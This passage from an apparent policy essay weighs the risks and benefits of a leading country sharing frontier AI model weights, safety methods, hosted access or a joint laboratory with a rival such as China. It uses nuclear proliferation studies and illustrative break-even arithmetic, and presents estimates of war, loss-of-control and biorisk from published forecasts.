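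Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied help in the form of weapon designs, material for bombs, or plants that can make such material. He found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, because it took them past the hardest steps. The Soviet Union gave such help to China, France to Israel, and China to Pakistan, and all three recipients built the bomb. Japan's first plant for extracting plutonium used a French design, but Japan has not built a bomb.

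In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argues that people have overstated the link between nuclear energy and the bomb. He agrees that a civilian programme gives a state more technical ability. But he argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, since its power stations depend on foreign fuel and parts.

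Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states receiving IAEA aid for peaceful nuclear technology were more likely to pursue weapons when that aid related to the fuel cycle, the processes that make and treat reactor fuel. This supports Fuhrmann's worry but brings it closer to Kroenig's, since fuel technology is the part of a civilian programme closest to bomb-making.

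Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change any of these results. The effect of nuclear assistance is also hard to separate from motive, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, and is more likely than others to build one even without them. Statistical controls for threats and wealth help, but they can't fully account for a motive that governments hide.

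### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

The nuclear studies suggest that the kind of help matters a good deal. Model weights resemble Kroenig's sensitive assistance because they let the recipient skip the hardest step, while most safety methods are closer to the locks for nuclear weapons that the United States described to the Soviet Union. Fuhrmann's finding about threats suggests that a frightened recipient is the most likely to turn what it receives into a weapon, so a transfer that failed to reassure China would also be the most dangerous kind. Miller's argument favours hosted access and joint projects, which, unlike a file of weights, would let the leader watch what the recipient did and give the recipient something to lose.

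But the studies are about whether a state without the bomb gets one. China already has frontier AI, so the closer comparison is with a state that would have built the bomb anyway but did so sooner with help. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, after spies had passed it the American design. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that it could have built one without them by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later. An AI transfer might save China four to nine months, though a few months may matter more in a field that moves so much faster.

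Soviet help to China shows how badly a supplier can misjudge a recipient. The Soviet Union began helping China, then its ally, with nuclear weapons in the late 1950s and stopped when the two fell out. China kept the knowledge it had gained and tested a bomb in 1964.

The same technology later spread further than Moscow could have planned. China gave Pakistan a bomb design. After Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found documents of Chinese origin that Libya had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. This is the nuclear case most like the onward spread that opponents of sharing AI fear, and it took two decades and involved several willing sellers.

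The record also covers the number of states with nuclear weapons, not the number of disasters. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the number of holders has grown from one to nine. Deterrence explains much of that restraint, but it does not protect against an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network by mistake or a criminal who has a copy of the model.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is easier to copy. Libya had Chinese bomb design documents but no bomb, because it could not make the enriched uranium. A thief who copied model weights would need only enough computing power to run them.

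## Weighing the two effects with numbers

A simple test compares the danger that sharing removes by calming the rival with the danger it adds. Sharing lowers the total risk of catastrophe when

q × r × W > h × L/12 + k

All the values below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Chance that fear of the lead ends in catastrophe, through war or a reckless race | 4% |
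| r | Part of that danger that disappears if the rival feels reassured | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that sharing does reassure the rival | 0.3 |
| L | Months by which the rival gets the capability sooner | 6 |
| h | Yearly chance of catastrophe from the rival having it | 1% |
| k | Added chance of catastrophe from copies or know-how leaking to others | 0.2% |

With these values, sharing removes 0.3 × 0.5 × 4% = 0.6 percentage points of risk. It adds 1% × 6/12 = 0.5 points from the rival having the model sooner and 0.2 points from leaks, a total of 0.7. Sharing would raise the risk by only 0.1 points, and if h were 0.7% instead of 1%, sharing would lower it.

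The break-even value of q is more useful than the verdict. It equals the added risk divided by r × W, which here is 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35. Someone who accepts the other inputs should favour the transfer if they think it has more than a 35% chance of reassuring the rival.

The break-even q depends on how the danger from fear compares with the danger from another holder, so thinking that AI is more dangerous in general doesn't change it. If W, h and k are all five times as large, the break-even q is still 0.35.

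The test can also fail whatever the value of q. In some of the race models, a smaller lead makes both sides more careless. In that case r could be negative, and reassuring the rival about the leader's intentions would not make up for it.

### When the lead is longer

If the rival is 18 months behind instead of six, sharing adds 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 points of risk. The break-even q rises to 0.85, and hardly anyone is that confident that sharing would reassure a rival.

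But a rival would probably fear an 18-month lead more than a six-month one. If W rises in proportion to the lead, to 12%, the break-even q falls to about 0.28, slightly lower than in the original case. The harm from leaks doesn't grow with the lead, so it matters less when the lead is long. If W keeps rising in proportion, the break-even q falls toward 0.25 as the lead grows but never goes below it.

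The case for sharing across a large gap therefore depends on how Beijing's fear grows with the American lead. If Beijing considers any lead equally threatening, sharing makes more sense when the lead is short. If it thinks a six-month lead is tolerable but an 18-month lead would be decisive, W could more than triple between the two, and sharing would make more sense when the lead is long.

Recent estimates of China's lag mostly fall between four and nine months. With W fixed at 4%, a lag in that range gives a break-even q between 0.27 and 0.48.

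### One gift or many

W must cover the same period as the reassurance. If there is a 4% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years, and a transfer calms the rival only for the six months until the leader's next model, the transfer can remove at most 0.2 points of that risk. That is too little to offset 0.7 points of added risk. The original example therefore fits only a very tense few months or a transfer that improves relations permanently.

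Regular transfers would keep the rival reassured, but two a year could add 1.4 percentage points of risk every year. With q at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the yearly danger from fear would have to exceed 9.3% to justify them. Sharing does much better if it leads to a lasting agreement to slow down, because the benefit then continues after the transfers stop.

### When a shared model replaces a riskier one

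The test has so far assumed that the rival's own model, once finished, would be as safe as the shared one, but it might be less safe. Suppose both sides would use models of this strength for the next two years. Without sharing, the rival would run its own model for the last 18 months at a 1.5% yearly risk, for a total of 2.25 percentage points. With sharing, it would run the leader's tested model for all 24 months at 1% a year, for a total of 2 points. Leaks would add 0.2 points, making 2.2, so sharing would slightly reduce the risk even if it reassured no one.

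The home-made model has to be much worse for this to work. The break-even yearly risk is just under 1.5% if the models stay in use for two years, and 2.4% if they stay in use for one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries and shows why a system the follower builds itself might be so dangerous. It separates the danger of running a model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. When the leader develops at the steady speed that best balances risk against delay, the chance of catastrophe is 57%, with 33 points coming from the follower's own development and 24 from the leader's. Gan calls these numbers a scenario, and several of his inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the split between the two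 countries is much more informative than the total.

But the rival would have to stop building its own models. If it ran the shared model as well as its own, the two risks in the example would add up to 4.25 points instead of one replacing the other. A government that feared hidden backdoors would probably run both.

Sharing research findings doesn't have this advantage, because the rival would use them to build its own models sooner. In Gan's scenario, halving the speed at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower lowers the chance of catastrophe by 11.2 points. About 7 of those points come from the leader being able to pause longer without being overtaken. Speeding up the flow of knowledge should raise that chance, unless the follower also learns about safety.

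### The value of waiting

The same arithmetic shows when a leader that is unsure about the rival should delay a transfer it can't undo. Suppose q is 0.4, so that sharing removes 0.8 points of risk. The leader thinks h is equally likely to be 0.5%, if the rival guards its models well, or 1.5%, if it doesn't.

| | h = 0.5% | h = 1.5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
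| Risk added | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Net benefit of sharing | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.10 |

Sharing now brings an average benefit of 0.1 points. If the leader could find out which case was true, it would share only in the good one, for an average benefit of 0.175. It should therefore wait, even though sharing now passes the test.

This holds only if the delay adds no more than 0.15 points of danger in the good case, about a fifth of the danger that sharing would remove there. Above that, the leader should share at once. A slow deterioration in relations probably wouldn't reach that limit, but a crisis in which the rival was considering an attack easily could. Waiting also has no value unless the leader learns something in those six months, for instance through joint security exercises or a trial of hosted access.

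### What published estimates suggest

The most relevant figures for W are about loss of control. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. If fear of a foreign rival accounted for about a quarter of that 15% risk, W would be close to 4% before adding the risk of war.

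The risk of war is harder to quantify. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a visible surge in a rival's AI might frighten leaders in the same way. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, W is smaller than many Americans assume, and Washington could lower it further by changing what it says, without giving China any new capability.

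A second paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests how large r could be in the best case. It models three companies that race because arriving early improves their chance of leading the market. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow down as much as if they had agreed on a common speed. Development would then take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. That removes 92% of the danger, so r would be 0.92.

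This is consistent with the race models in which level rivals are dangerous. In those models a level rival can still win by taking one more risk, whereas in Gan's ideal case nobody can win by hurrying. After a single transfer there is still a prize to win, so r should be much lower for one gift than for complete and permanent openness. Gan adds that publication is delayed in practice, that companies keep some research private, and that his model leaves out foreign rivals.

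The best published figures for h are about pathogens. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Models had already reached that level, although the median respondent did not expect it until after 2030.

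*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. That chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped plan the attack. GovAI's summary of the paper gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

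The extra danger in these estimates is roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year, close to the illustrative h of 1%. But the estimates cover every possible attacker in a world where many people can use such AI. One government that kept the weights secret would add much less of this danger, though cyberattacks and accidents would add some. An h of 0.3% would cut the added risk to 0.35 points and the break-even q to about 0.18.

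The same forecasts can be used to estimate k. The specialists lowered their estimate from 1.5% to 0.4% if the safeguards came back and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. According to a memo on the forecasts, the safeguards included keeping the weights of frontier models closed. A leak would undo that safeguard, so it could add up to 1.1 percentage points of risk a year until equally strong open models appeared. If a transferred model had a 30% chance of leaking, and open models would have caught up six months later, k would be at most 0.3 × 1.1 × 0.5, or about 0.17%, which is close to the illustrative value. If the rival was certain to publish the model, k could be as high as 0.55%.

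### Comparing the forms of sharing

Sharing only safety methods barely reduces the lead, so r might be 0.1. The rival gets no dangerous capability sooner, so L is 0, and k might be 0.05%. With q at 0.3, the gain is 0.12 percentage points and the added risk is 0.05 percentage points. The break-even q is 0.125.

The result is fragile if the methods also speed up the rival's research, a danger Bucknall and colleagues raise. Saving the rival one month would add 0.08 points of risk and push the break-even q to 0.33.

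On the other hand, safety methods can prevent accidents without reassuring anyone. Suppose accidents with the rival's own models carry a yearly risk of 0.5%, and the methods cut that by a fifth, or 0.1 percentage points. A fifth is not extreme, since in Gan's two-country scenario, a follower that matched the leader's safety research during a joint one-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 22%. Racing developers would cancel some of the gain by going faster. In Gan's model of companies, this cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain from more productive safety research. That would leave a reduction of about 0.07 points a year, still more than the risk that sharing is assumed to add.

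The table compares five forms of sharing, with W at 4%. For hosted access, h is 0.2% on the assumption that monitoring stops four-fifths of the danger, and k is assumed to be 0.05% because of distillation. For published research, L is four months, based on the AI Futures Project's guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, and k is 0.3% because anyone could use the results. The joint laboratory has the same L as sharing weights, and its k is 0.3% because more people would handle the models.

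| Form | r | Risk removed if q = 0.3 | Risk added | Break-even q | Net benefit if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Hosted access | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Published research | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Safety methods | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Joint laboratory | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.40 |

Sharing safety methods passes the test most easily but would remove only 0.4 of the 4 points of danger, even if it were certain to reassure the rival. Sharing weights can remove much more, but it has to be better than the other options as well as better than doing nothing. With these inputs, it is better than doing nothing if q is above 0.35, but better than sharing safety methods only if q is above 0.41.

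The joint laboratory looks best because it removes much of the reason to race. That result depends on an r of 0.8, which assumes both governments would stop competing outside the laboratory. If they kept secret programmes and r fell to 0.3, the break-even q would be 0.67.

The table uses the same q for every form of sharing, but a small gesture is less convincing than a large one. If q were only 0.1 for safety methods, they would fail the test on reassurance alone, and sharing them would have to be justified by the accidents it prevents. The test also leaves out ordinary benefits such as better medicines and wider research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing weights. Someone who agrees should accept a somewhat higher break-even risk.

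### If the main worry is war

For someone who mainly fears a war between the United States and China, most of the danger on the right-hand side disappears, leaving only the chance that the rival uses the shared model in a way that starts one. If h is 0.2% and k is 0.05%, the added risk is 0.15 percentage points and the break-even q is only 0.075. This person should usually favour sharing, including weights, unless they think that war over AI is very unlikely or that two equally armed rivals would be quicker to attack.

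Sharing model weights may not be necessary, though. Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do. If she is right, showing the rival test results and letting inspectors visit would remove much of the danger while adding little of its own, and the leader should try that first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cooperation need not make military escalation more likely and might make it less likely.

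### If the main worry is loss of control

Sharing could lower the risk of losing control of AI by reassuring a frightened rival that might otherwise race, but it could also raise that risk because the new holder may have an accident. Sharing is worthwhile if it slows both sides down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that states tend to accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the risks they see in hurrying. Sharing reduces that gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger catastrophe does not deter racers, because it would hurt them all alike, but that dividing the prize can stop them from rushing. A leader could divide the income from AI without handing over a model, which would add very little risk.

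Roussel and colleagues' equations show how bad states must think a catastrophe would be before they will pause. Suppose that the loser of the race gets nothing, and that a racer has an 82% chance of beating an equal rival that pauses. Two level states can then both keep a pause if each considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If the leader would have a 73% chance of winning an equal race, the laggard will join a pause only if this ratio is at least 2.8. Levelling therefore makes a joint pause possible at ratios between 1.6 and 2.8. But a level state would pause alone only if the ratio were at least 8.9, so below that it would still need to trust the other to pause.

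Sharing also takes away the leader's chance to pause safely on its own. In Gan's two-country scenario, an unrestrained race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a leader that pauses alone for a year lowers it to 29%. A one-year joint pause lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, but a three-year joint pause lowers it to 2.3%. If sharing leads to either a three-year joint pause or an unrestrained race, it carries less risk than a year's pause alone only when the chance of the joint pause is above 66%. If the joint pause would last only one year, that threshold rises to 96%. But if the leader would never have paused alone, any chance of a joint pause is an improvement.

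These figures assume that the danger in both countries ends when the first one finishes developing the technology. If the follower has to complete its own development, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%.

Agreements between equals may also be shorter. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheat who starts later can catch up faster, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, a pause can hold for nearly 19 months when one side is six months ahead. Between equals, it can hold for about 12 months if a cheat needs a year's worth of progress to win, but can't begin if six months' worth is enough.

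Someone who mainly fears loss of control should therefore favour sharing safety methods now, and a joint laboratory if both governments would really merge their work. They should oppose a one-off transfer of weights unless it comes with a slowdown that both sides can check, or the transferred model would replace a clearly riskier one. Their position should also depend on whether they expect the leading power to use its lead to be careful.

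### If the main worry is misuse

For someone who mainly fears that criminals or terrorists will get hold of dangerous models, W is small. If W is 1% and the other inputs stay the same, the break-even q is 1.4, which is impossible. This person should oppose sharing weights and publishing research, and prefer hosted access with strong monitoring.

They also have a reason to bargain. If Chinese companies will publish an equally strong model in six months anyway, withholding the American one reduces risk by at most about 0.55 points. The biology forecasts imply that keeping such models closed and screening DNA orders could together reduce risk by 1.1 points every year. A deal in which China kept its strongest models closed and screened DNA orders, in return for hosted access or even a well-guarded copy of the weights, might therefore prevent more misuse than refusing to share. The deal would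 have to last much longer than six months, and theft of the weights could still ruin it.

Few people care about only one of these dangers, so the weight they give each one matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* found that, in a 2022 tournament, both experts and skilled general forecasters considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament ended before the current models existed, so its forecasts are weak evidence of how much those models have raised the danger from pathogens.
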